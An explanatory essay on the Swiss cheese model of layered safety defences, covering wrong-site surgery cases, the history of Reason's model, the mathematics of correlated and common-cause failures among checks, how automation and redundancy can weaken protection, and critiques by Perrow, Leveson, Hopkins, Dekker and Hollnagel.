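# The Swiss cheese model of layered defences, and what happens when automation removes a human check

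## What layered defences and human checkpoints are

The Swiss cheese model is a way of picturing accidents in systems with several imperfect safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, each weakness is a hole in the slice, and harm follows when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. The British psychologist James Reason published the best-known version of the model in 2000, and high-risk industries and hospitals have used it widely since. A safeguard, also called a layer, barrier or defence, is any measure that can stop a hazard from causing harm. It may be an alarm, a locked door, a written rule or a person who checks an action before it goes ahead. Machines now do much of this human checking, which sometimes adds a layer and sometimes removes one.

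### A knee operation in Fresno

Hospitals use several layers of defence against operating on the wrong part of the body. PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists three: conventions for showing left and right on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site when the surgeon first meets the patient, and a second protocol for checking the records and the mark in the operating room. American hospitals also hold a time-out, a planned pause before the procedure in which the team confirms the patient, the site and the operation.

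None of the checks in place stopped an operation at Fresno Surgical Hospital in early 2011. State inspectors reconstructed it in the California Department of Public Health's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2011). The patient had come for an arthroscopy of his left knee, an examination of the joint through a thin scope.

| Time | Layer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:20 | Consent form | The patient signed for surgery on the left knee |
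| 1:40 | Site mark | A nurse found no mark, could not find the surgeon and asked a physician assistant to make one |
| 1:44 | Anaesthetic evaluation | The anaesthesiologist wrote down the right knee |
| 1:51 | Check on entering the room | The nurse brought the patient in without rechecking the mark |
| From 1:54 | Positioning | The physician assistant put the tourniquet on the right thigh and the right knee in the leg holder |
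| About 2:00 | Cleaning and draping | The nurse cleaned the right leg and a stand-in technician draped it; neither looked for the mark |
| 2:05 | Time-out | The whole team took part and recorded the right knee as the correct site |

The surgeon finished at 2:25. Three minutes later he came back into the room, asked the team which knee he had operated on, and realised it was the wrong one.

The consent form listed the correct side. The error seems to have persisted because each person took the previous person's work as evidence of which side was correct. The nurse cleaned the leg that already had the tourniquet on it, the technician draped the leg that was already clean, and by 2:05 everything on the table indicated the right knee rather than the left. The hospital responded partly by limiting the time-out to patient, side and procedure, and moving antibiotics, implants and equipment to a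 separate checklist. It also required every team member to confirm the side aloud.

Saying it aloud can fail too. *Wrong Knee Again!* (2025), from the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions, retells a later California case in which a surgeon correctly initialed a 73-year-old man's right knee, then operated on the left. The time-out record has a "yes" beside the team's agreement on the side and site, but nobody in the operating room had looked for the initials. A nurse in the recovery area found them still visible on the right knee.

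### Slices, holes and the path through them

The usual reference for the Swiss cheese model is Reason's three-page article "Human error" in the *British Medical Journal*. It divides the defensive layers of a high-technology system into three groups. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others rely on people, such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators, and the rest depend on procedures and administrative controls.

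Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A nurse may check every mark in the morning and miss one at the end of a long list. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many layers briefly line up and open a path from the hazard to the victim. PSNet warns that a single emergency may defeat all three of its surgical checks together, although the picture can suggest that each hole appears independently of the others.

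Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effect is direct and usually short-lived. His example is Chernobyl, where operators violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by earlier decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They can lie dormant for years, and the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes. Latent conditions make workplace errors more likely, for instance through time pressure or fatigue, and leave long-lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm nobody can trust.

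The hand surgeon David Ring published an account of his own error at Massachusetts General Hospital that shows both kinds of weakness. He had performed a carpal tunnel release on a woman who needed trigger finger surgery instead. *Anatomy of a Surgical Error*, from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, describes the day in detail. Ring's incision was an active failure. So was a nurse's mistake in taking his conversation with the patient, in Spanish, for the time-out, which never took place. The underlying weaknesses included a hospital policy that had a nurse mark the wrist rather than the incision site, and a marker whose ink washed off when staff cleaned the skin. No interpreter was available, so Ring spoke to the patient himself. Delays had moved the operation to another room with different staff, so the nurse who had assessed the patient was not there.

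Active failures and latent conditions call for different remedies. The exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee, but a hospital can find a bad marker or an unworkable rule before it hurts anyone. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which will keep coming until somebody drains the swamp, his image for latent conditions.

### How the model came about

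The idea of layered defences is older than the Swiss cheese model. In military use, defence in depth means arranging successive lines so that an attacker who breaks through the first meets another. Nuclear engineers applied the same principle to reactors, using cooling equipment, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature, and a heavy containment structure around the reactor. Kjellén and Albrechtsen (2017), in *Accident theory and models*, note that the barriers in the model were at first physical, like these, and that the word later came to cover almost any measure against accidents.

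Reason got the principle from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), which draws on conversations with both men, they met in 1981 at a conference prompted by the Three Mile Island reactor accident. In a pub in 1987, when Reason was struggling with a book, Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. The book, *Human Error*, came out in 1990 and extended the principle from equipment to whole organisations. Its diagram had five planes: senior decision-makers, line management, the preconditions for work, the work itself, and the defences. Reason's own contribution was a medical metaphor, the "resident pathogen" that is present in a body long before illness breaks out. He first wrote of latent errors, but changed the term to latent conditions on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness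 without being an error.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason reduced the diagram to hazards, defences and losses. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, had suggested the image of Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason adopted it in 2000 to present the model to doctors, whom he expected to know less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power. This simple version made the model famous and is the one its critics attack.

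### What a human checkpoint contributes

At a human checkpoint, a person must examine an action before it takes effect and can stop it. The surgical time-out is a checkpoint, but the recovery nurse's discovery of the initials was not, because the operation was over. A person at a checkpoint can contribute other information, time, the power to stop the action, and knowledge of its purpose. Cases from surgery show what happens when one of these is missing.

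The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory traced wrong-site errors to misinformation, such as a wrong entry in the schedule or consent form, and to misperception, including confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. A checker who reads the same faulty schedule as the surgeon will agree with the surgeon. The check can catch the error only if the checker consults another source, such as the patient or a mark on the skin.

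A person who spots an error in time may still be unable, or feel unable, to stop it. *The Other Side* (Vincent, 2003) describes an operation on a woman with an early cancer of the vulva. A trainee had just read in her chart that the positive biopsy came from the left side, and he told the senior surgeon so before the first cut. The surgeon remembered taking the sample from the right. The trainee gave way and removed healthy tissue. In a survey Vincent cites, pilots agreed almost unanimously that junior team members should question senior ones, while nearly a quarter of consultant surgeons said they should not. After a wrong-knee operation, a San Francisco hospital told the California Department of Public Health (2010) that it had retrained its nurses in their responsibility to speak up and stop the process.

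A procedure can include a pause for people to raise objections. Ring says the time-out at Massachusetts General became a "hard stop" after his error, meaning the surgeon does not get the knife until everyone has agreed. Without such a pause, people have to interrupt work already under way to object.

Knowledge of purpose is harder to write into a procedure. In Vincent's case, the chief of pathology raised the alarm the next day. The specimen's label, "right", matched the operation the surgeon had performed, so comparing those two entries would not have revealed the error. The pathologist knew the operation was meant to remove a cancer, but the tissue contained no cancer.

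Many people do this sort of checking even though it isn't their job. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's 1997 remark that the productive and protective parts of a system are often hard to tell apart. Reason gave pilots, air traffic controllers and train drivers as examples of people who are both. This matters for automation because a manager who automates a driver's productive work may also remove an unlisted defence. The manager may not be able to foresee the loss from past records, because a problem that somebody quietly corrects is seldom recorded.

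### Four ways in which automation removes a check

The sorting below is this reference's own, and a single accident can involve more than one of the four. The surgical examples are hypothetical.

1. *It replaces the person.* Software sends an order straight from the surgeon's office to the operating list, and the clerk who used to type it in, and sometimes rang back to query it, is gone. Everything the clerk contributed goes too, unless the designers noticed it and built a substitute.

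2. *It acts before the person can.* An operator may have the right information and full authority to intervene, and still be useless if the machine completes the action in less time than it takes to read the screen.

3. *It feeds several layers from one source.* Suppose the patient's wristband, the operating list and the display on the wall all draw on one electronic record. Staff who carefully compare the three will find perfect agreement even when the record has the wrong knee.

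4. *It leaves the person in place but no longer looking.* A machine that is nearly always right gives its supervisor a reason to stop checking. Researchers call this reduced monitoring automation complacency. The related term automation bias covers people who follow a machine's cue, or wait for one, in place of checking other evidence. An organisation chart will still show the layer as present.

Some of these weaknesses can arise without automation. In Fresno, the people who handled the leg after the tourniquet was applied all relied on it to tell them which leg was correct, and the full team took part in a time-out without anyone looking for the mark. Automation can make the same weaknesses easier to create and spread them across many more cases.

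Automation can also add a layer. Reason lists automatic shutdowns among the defences, and a machine can monitor a pressure gauge all night without a lapse in attention. At Chernobyl, people opened holes in the defences by disabling systems meant to protect the plant. The effect of a new machine therefore depends largely on whether it works alongside the old check or replaces it and, if it replaces it, on which dangers each would have missed.

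### Kinds of evidence, and why they can disagree

Accident reports give the fullest account of how layers fail in real work. However, investigators write them after the defences have failed, so the reports rarely include checks that worked. In a survey of hand surgeons that Vincent cites, 20% of the 1,000 respondents had operated on the wrong site at least once in their careers, and another 16% had prepared to do so but noticed before cutting. A layer worked for that 16%, so there was no accident to investigate. An investigator's theory also affects the findings, and someone who sets out to find latent conditions will usually find some. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape how the analysis is done and, through that, its results.

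Experiments can supply the total number of errors, which accident reports lack. The researcher plants a known number of errors and can then measure the share that a checker misses. However, the participants know they are in a study, the errors may come far more often than in ordinary work, and usually nobody gets hurt when a checker misses one.

Trials and field records come from real work, but serious failures are often too rare to compare. PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019) estimates that such errors occur in about one in 112,000 operations. At that rate, a million operations would produce about nine errors, and it would be hard to tell whether a reform had halved that number or luck had. The counts also depend on what they include. PSNet's estimate leaves out procedures outside the operating room, while the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reports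 one wrong-site procedure in 63,603 for that state in 2010–2011. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 127 reports of wrong surgery for 2024 in its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), with missing or incomplete time-outs among the leading contributors. Hospitals report to it voluntarily, so it warns against using the figures to infer rates or trends.

The record of AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running commands or changing files) is newer than any of these. The most relevant part begins in 2025, and much of it comes from the companies that build the agents. Where a person has to approve an agent's actions, the log can show that somebody clicked "yes", just as the form in the second knee case had a "yes" on it.

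## The probability theory of layers

### Multiplying miss rates

A layer's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share that gets past every layer. If a miss by one layer does not change the chance of a miss by another, the layers fail independently, and the joint miss rate is the product of their separate rates. Suppose a clerk misses 10% of wrong surgical orders and a nurse would miss 5% of the same orders. If they fail independently, together they let through 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

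Suppose the hospital replaces both the clerk and the nurse with software that misses 1% of wrong orders. The software misses a tenth as many as the clerk and a fifth as many as the nurse, but twice as many wrong orders get through as before. To do better than the two layers it replaces, the software would need a miss rate below the product of theirs, which is 0.5%. A trial that compares the software with only the clerk or only the nurse doesn't test this. If the hospital had kept both people and added the software, the joint miss rate would have fallen to 0.005%.

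The product rule also explains why engineers want systems that fail independently. Showing directly that a failure is rare takes a great deal of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, put the requirement at about 4,600 failure-free trials for 99% confidence that a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 for once in 10,000. At that rate, a claim of once in a million would need about 4.6 million trials. If engineers knew that two systems failed independently, 4,600 failure-free trials of each would support much the same claim about both failing together.

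But they have to know the joint miss rate, and separate trials of the clerk and the nurse can't determine it. Miss rates of 10% and 5% are compatible with any joint rate from zero (the clerk and the nurse never miss the same order) to 5% (the clerk misses everything the nurse misses). If the true figure is 3%, the software that misses 1% is a big improvement after all.

### Why separate checkers miss the same cases

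Two people who have never met can still miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematical consequences in a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote on the answer. The same mathematics applies to two checks on a surgical order.

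Take one dangerous case. Let a be the probability that the first check misses it, and b the probability that the second does. Assume that for this particular case the two fail independently, so that both miss it with probability ab. The values of a and b vary from case to case. Call their averages A and B, and write a = A + d and b = B + e, where d and e measure how much harder than average this case is for each check. Multiplying out gives:

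ab = AB + Ae + Bd + de

Over all cases d and e average zero, so the two middle terms vanish, leaving:

joint miss rate = AB + average of de

The last term is the covariance of difficulty. It is positive when the cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's own result concerns versions from a single population of programmers, for whom a and b are the same. The covariance then becomes the average of d², which is a variance, so it can't be negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard. Two checks of the same kind can therefore at best match the product rule, and in practice they will do worse.

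How much worse depends on the spread of difficulty. Here is an invented example with two similar checks:

| Kind of case | Share of all cases | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.24% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.76% |

Each check catches nine cases in ten, so the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is 6.8%. A miss by the first check is evidence that the case is hard, and the second check misses 68% of the cases the first missed. A third check of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to 5.5%, whereas the product rule predicts 0.1%.

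That example has an extreme spread of difficulty, but a milder spread also matters when the target failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs voting by majority would fail on less than one input in a billion. With this spread of difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. If an input causes more than half of the population to fail, a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer on that input.

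The difficulty of each case is usually unknown, so the formula is better for explaining failures than for predicting them. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how often a pair fails together and can't infer it from the separate rates. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs supports this. A partial remedy is to sort cases into classes, multiply the miss rates within each class, and average the results, weighted by each class's share of cases. In the example above, this gives 6.8% instead of 1%. But difficulty probably varies within the hard class too, so nobody should claim a figure below 6.8%.

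### Checks that work differently

Covariance can also be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs written by deliberately different methods, and showed that these could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently. Suppose dangerous cases come in two equally common kinds. One check misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and the other misses 18% of the first and 2% of the second. Each check misses 10% of cases overall, but both miss the same case only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

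Something like this turned up in a study of railway signalling. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data on computer science students who looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested what it did. One fault in the second program escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. Another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From these proportions the researchers calculated the share of faults that two rounds of checking would leave behind:

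| Checks applied | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program the mixed pair did better than independence would predict, and in the first it did slightly worse. In both it beat two rounds of code reading, even though code reading was the better single method. A weaker check can therefore be the better addition, provided it misses different things. These figures are calculated from sixteen faults, on the assumption that reader and tester fail independently on any given fault. If the second method is poor enough, repeating the good one works better. Littlewood and colleagues add in their 2001 review that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in advance for a real system.

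The same reasoning applies to software that AI writes and AI checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the two share blind spots. The ratio is specific to each pair, since a checker may be independent of one code-writing model and not of another. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Ghanem expects models from a common source to fail together when they build, defend and test the same software, but calls this a hypothesis because the measurements so far cover only related pairs.

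### Shared causes and what counts as a layer

Layers can also fail together when a single problem, such as a power cut or a faulty sensor, disables several of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to account for it is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that would also disable its duplicate.

Say a shut-off valve fails to close with probability 0.01, and beta is 0.1. The shared part of that probability is then 0.001 and the valve's own part is 0.009. A redundant pair fails if the shared cause strikes or if both valves fail separately:

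0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

The product rule would give 0.0001, about eleven times too low. A third valve would hardly help, because the 0.001 probability of a shared-cause failure remains however many valves there are. Halving beta, perhaps by giving the second valve its own power supply, would cut the pair's failure probability to about 0.0006. Engineers estimate beta from failure records or by scoring a design against a checklist, so the last digit of 0.0011 is not very reliable.

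Chemical and oil companies routinely multiply failure probabilities using layer of protection analysis, one of several methods described in IEC 61511, the international standard on automatic safety systems in process plants. Analysts estimate how often the initial problem occurs, multiply by the probability that each layer fails, and compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. They may count only independent protection layers. Each must be able to prevent the specific event in question, and must not depend on whatever caused the event or on any other layer in the calculation. It must also be auditable and reliable enough to cut the risk at least tenfold.

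Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years. Behind it are an operator who responds to an alarm (failing one time in ten), an automatic shutdown (one in a hundred) and a relief valve (one in a hundred). Multiplying these figures gives an accident once in a million years. But if the alarm and the shutdown both read the same temperature sensor, the analyst may count only one of them. Leaving out the operator changes the figure to once in 100,000 years, although the plant's equipment is the same.

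Several of the surgical checks would fail these criteria. The people who prepared the leg in Fresno weren't independent of whoever had put on the tourniquet, and an auditor can't tell from a "yes" on a time-out form whether anybody looked. To find out, the auditor has to test the check, for instance by planting errors.

### Speed

An operator's response to an alarm counts as a layer only if there is time for it to work. How much harm happens in the meantime is a matter of simple arithmetic:

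actions taken before a halt = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a program is wrongly changing patient records, and the staff need three minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the program. They will have three records to repair if it makes one change a minute, but equally competent staff will have 9,000 if it makes 50 changes a second. To limit the faster program to three wrong changes, they would have to stop it within 60 milliseconds, which no person can do.

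Having a person approve every change before it takes effect removes the delay, but the program still proposes changes faster than a person can review them. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each change can check 120 an hour, and the program proposes 180,000 an hour, so the hospital would need 1,500 reviewers. A single reviewer who examines a random sample sees one change in 1,500. Even if that reviewer never makes a mistake, the layer's miss rate is above 99.9%. A filter that picks out suspicious changes would make better use of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer could then catch only what the filter had picked.

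The remaining options are to slow the program down or to delay when its changes take effect. If every change waits ten minutes before it takes effect, three minutes is enough to cancel all of them, but every correct change is also ten minutes late. A delay works for billing records but much less well for anything a surgeon needs immediately.

### When an extra layer backfires

By the arithmetic so far, an extra check may be useless, but it can't let more dangerous cases through as long as adding it changes nothing else. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding a check may change other things. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

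One reason is that a new component can bring a new shared cause of failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each engine stops on one flight in 1,000 and catches fire on one in a million, that all these failures are independent, and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With two engines, the aircraft is lost on about three flights in a million, one because both engines stop and two because of fire. With four engines, the risk of all engines stopping practically disappears, but fire alone brings down the aircraft on about four flights in a million. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new recruit might be an insider placed by terrorists.

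People may also slacken when they know that somebody else is checking too. Suppose one inspector working alone misses 10% of dangerous cases. Two such inspectors, failing independently, would together miss 1% if each tried as hard as before. If each relaxes and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful inspector. The pair does better than the single inspector only if each misses less than about 32%.

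Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels better protected takes more risks. If a second layer cuts the joint miss rate from 10% to 1%, running ten times as many hazardous operations will bring the number of misses back to its earlier level.

Ghaffarzadegan reports two criticisms of Sagan's article. Yellman objected that it overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that guards count as redundant components at all, since each may be unable to do the whole job alone. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force partly supported Sagan. Insiders made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, while overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed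 as their number rises, so the simulation shows how redundancy could backfire rather than how often it does.

Sagan's argument seems strongest where the layers consist of people who know about one another, or where the new component can do damage. It is weaker for two separate shutdown circuits, because installing the second doesn't make the first less reliable, although it might make the plant's managers less careful. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) extends the point from guards to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

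It also applies when the added check is automated. Suppose the hospital keeps its clerk and nurse and adds the software that misses 1% of errors. If both people keep checking as before, and all three checks fail independently, the joint miss rate is 0.005%. If both rely on the software and stop checking, the rate is 1%, twice what it was before the software was added.

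## What critics say the Swiss cheese model leaves out

The calculations above mostly treat a layer as something that either catches a dangerous case or misses it. Several critics think this is too simple, because a safeguard is also part of the system and can disturb the other parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), before Reason drew his first diagram.

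### Safeguards that start accidents

Perrow argued that in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack in which to stop it. He called these combined failures normal accidents because they follow from the way the system is built, though they may be rare.

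An added safety device can start such an accident, much as an extra engine can start a fire in Sagan's example. Perrow's examples include the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, whose builders added zirconium plates to the bottom of the vessel late in the project as a precaution. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The previous section counted a relief valve as a layer that fails to open one time in a hundred. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it. Reason's picture can show a defence failing to stop a hazard, as a hole in a slice, but it has no obvious way to show a defence creating the hazard.

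Perrow limited his claim to a minority of accidents. In most, he held, one component breaks and the consequences follow in an expected order. Researchers at Berkeley replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet run for years with very few disasters. Perrow's argument is probably most useful as a reason to ask what else a proposed safeguard can do besides its job.

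### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer known for investigating the Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents, goes further than Perrow and argues that an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers specified.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, puts safety in the same class as gridlock on a road. Nobody can predict gridlock by studying cars one at a time, because it depends on the number of lanes, the hour, and how many drivers remember the last jam and leave early. An aircraft's weight is different, because an engineer can find it by adding up the weights of the parts. Studying parts separately and combining the results works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them. It must also be enough to examine their interactions two at a time. The product rule for miss rates relies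 on the first condition, independence.

One of her examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software blocked reverse thrust until sensors showed weight on both main landing gear legs, to prevent its use in flight. The pilots landed fast on a wet runway with one side low, and about nine seconds passed before the second leg took enough weight. The sensors and software worked as designed, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

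Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a loss of control. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, describe its three building blocks. Safety constraints are the conditions that must hold to keep people from getting hurt. A control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforces those constraints, with commands going down and reports coming up. Each controller, human or automatic, needs a process model, which is a working picture of what it controls. In these terms, the software at Warsaw had a wrong process model, because it treated an aircraft on the runway as still flying.

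### Are the slices dominoes?

Leveson has also written that "Reason reinvented the domino model". The domino model comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), in which a person's ancestry and social environment lead to a personal fault, then an unsafe act, an accident and an injury, like a row of falling dominoes. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare give a chain of the same form for the DC-10 airliner, in which the cargo door fails, the floor collapses, the hydraulics fail and the aircraft crashes. In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2010), Leveson also objects that Reason's model assumes the barriers are independent and treats the lining up of the holes as partly a matter of chance.

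The sociologist Andrew Hopkins answered her in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), an essay for a volume in Reason's honour. His reply rests on two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause produces its result by itself, as the fall of the first domino brings down the row. A necessary cause is one without which the result would not have happened. In Reason's model, each layer's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, since the next layer will normally hold. Even Heinrich admitted that many things could break his chain.

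Hopkins also rejects her claims that the model assumes a single root cause, dwells on human error, and ignores the organisation and events years before an accident. He seems clearly right, since Reason's 1997 book traces front-line errors back to the workplace and to management, and allows for accidents with no front-line error at all. Hopkins gives as examples the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where no unsafe act by the crew contributed.

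He is much less convincing on interacting layers. He writes that independent barriers would almost never fail together, then adds in a footnote that real barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse. He says this "is not the fault of the model", and nothing in Reason's theory forbids dependent layers. But when one layer brings down the others, they behave like dominoes, and a drawing of four slices doesn't show whether the layers are independent.

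The Warsaw accident poses a different problem for the model. Hopkins's test is that the accident would not have occurred if any one barrier had worked as intended, but the block on reverse thrust did work as intended. An investigator can still fit the accident to the model afterwards by calling the landing-gear rule a latent condition. A "hole" then means little more than anything that contributed to the accident, and that definition doesn't help a designer find the next one.

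Hopkins gives a better answer in his main text, where he argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and that asking why leads back to the organisation, possibly to a small number of causes. *Linate and Überlingen* similarly argues that many accidents in European airspace share a core set of causes. If so, tracing holes back to management is sound advice, but the model's image of holes lining up by chance is misleading.

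### Linearity and ordinary variation

Sidney Dekker objects to the whole way of thinking that he believes the model represents. In *Safety Differently* (2015), he argues that it inherits from Descartes and Newton the idea that causes and effects run in a line and are proportional in size. He says that in real organisations, small, banal features of normal work can slowly grow into a disaster. Larouzee and Le Coze summarise an earlier paper in which he argues that people who think of a system as separable parts will try to perfect each part and neglect how the whole behaves.

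Hopkins is persuasive on the physics. Nothing in Newton's laws requires a great effect to have a great cause, and a light pull on a trigger can kill someone. He also responds persuasively to Dekker, who questions the value of retrospective analysis because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that an investigator looking for necessary causes doesn't have to predict anything, only to find something that would have prevented this accident and may prevent others like it.

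The objection about hindsight is harder to dismiss. Hopkins accepts that hindsight biases the search for someone to blame, but calls it a virtue when the aim is prevention. He also says that any accident has infinitely many necessary causes, and that investigators should pick the ones somebody could control. Knowing the outcome can distort that choice too, by making one warning look much clearer than it was at the time, among all the others that came to nothing.

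Erik Hollnagel argues that an accident can happen without any failure, even a hidden one. People at work constantly adjust to shortages of time, staff and information, and their adjustments usually succeed. Sometimes, though, several ordinary variations reinforce one another and have a disproportionately large effect. The wrong operation at Massachusetts General partly fits this description, because a late-running list, a change of room and a surgeon who spoke to his patient in her own language are all unremarkable. Hollnagel classed Reason's model as "complex linear". He saw it as an advance on the domino model because it includes latent conditions, but not as a systemic model, in which causes and effects interact.

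The critics also disagree with each other. Hollnagel holds that ordinary cause and effect can't explain emergent outcomes, those that arise from interactions. Leveson replies that their causes lie in the interactions, and that in 40 years she has found hardly any properly investigated accident that nobody could explain. She also accuses him of leaving out the machines. He cites unstable fighter aircraft as systems "we are unable to control", but she points out that computers control them, and that they would otherwise crash on every flight. Her complaint matters for automation because she expects software's role to grow while human operators' role stays level or shrinks. If she is right, a theory built mainly on how operators adapt will cover less and less of what happens.

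### What people see in the picture

A simple picture might still be useful if everyone understood it the same way. Thomas Perneger's *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) reports a test of whether they do. He showed people the drawing with its main labels hidden and asked what its parts meant, first at a 2004 conference on health care quality in Amsterdam and then online. Of the 159 people who gave usable answers, he analysed the 85 who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model. They came from 31 countries, and nine in ten thought the model very or quite useful.

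All the statements below fit Reason's model, in Perneger's judgment:

| Statement | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 31% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
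| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |

The average score was 15.3 out of 23, where random answers would have given 11.5. This overstates how well respondents understood the model, because leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as a correct answer, so somebody who ticked nothing would have scored 12. On average, they ticked 5.3 of the 11 statements that fit the model. The sample was self-selected, nobody had validated the questionnaire, and the marking followed one man's interpretation of the drawing.

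Perneger at first marked two statements wrong, but after other experts advised him, he called them ambiguous and left them out of the scores. One was that the arrow is the series of events leading to a medical error. He accepted this for cases where the error is itself the harm, as in wrong-site surgery. The other was that a slice could be a health care professional. He decided this could be right if the person's main role was to prevent errors or harm, which excludes a clerk who mainly types orders but also queries any that look odd.

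Investigators can also take the model too literally. In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2004), Young, Shorrock and colleagues complained of a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions" in transport investigations, even where the main cause might have been a simple mistake at the controls. Reason had already written in 1997 that the focus might have shifted too far towards causes remote from the event.

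### What the reviews concluded

In 2006 Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, published a review of the model (EEC Note 13/06) by Reason, its inventor; Hollnagel, one of its chief critics; and Jean Pariès. According to Underwood and Waterson, the review describes an accident as an unlikely and often unforeseeable combination of factors from different levels of a system. The order of the slices was never meant to be chronological. The three also wrote that it was unfair to criticise the model for being unspecific, because Reason had not intended it for detailed analysis of accidents, and that a new model need not make an old one obsolete.

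The review also contains a larger concession, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" because no decisive experiment could count against it. Critics therefore can't disprove the model, but a model that fits every accident can't be evidence about any of them.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model on other grounds. They call it systemic because it includes senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff, and they point out that critics ignore Reason's other versions. One from 1995 used two-headed arrows to show feedback and presented the accident as a loss of control over risks, which sounds much like Leveson's view. But Reason soon dropped that version, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work that used it. The critics may therefore be unfair to Reason but right about the drawing that hospitals and airlines use.

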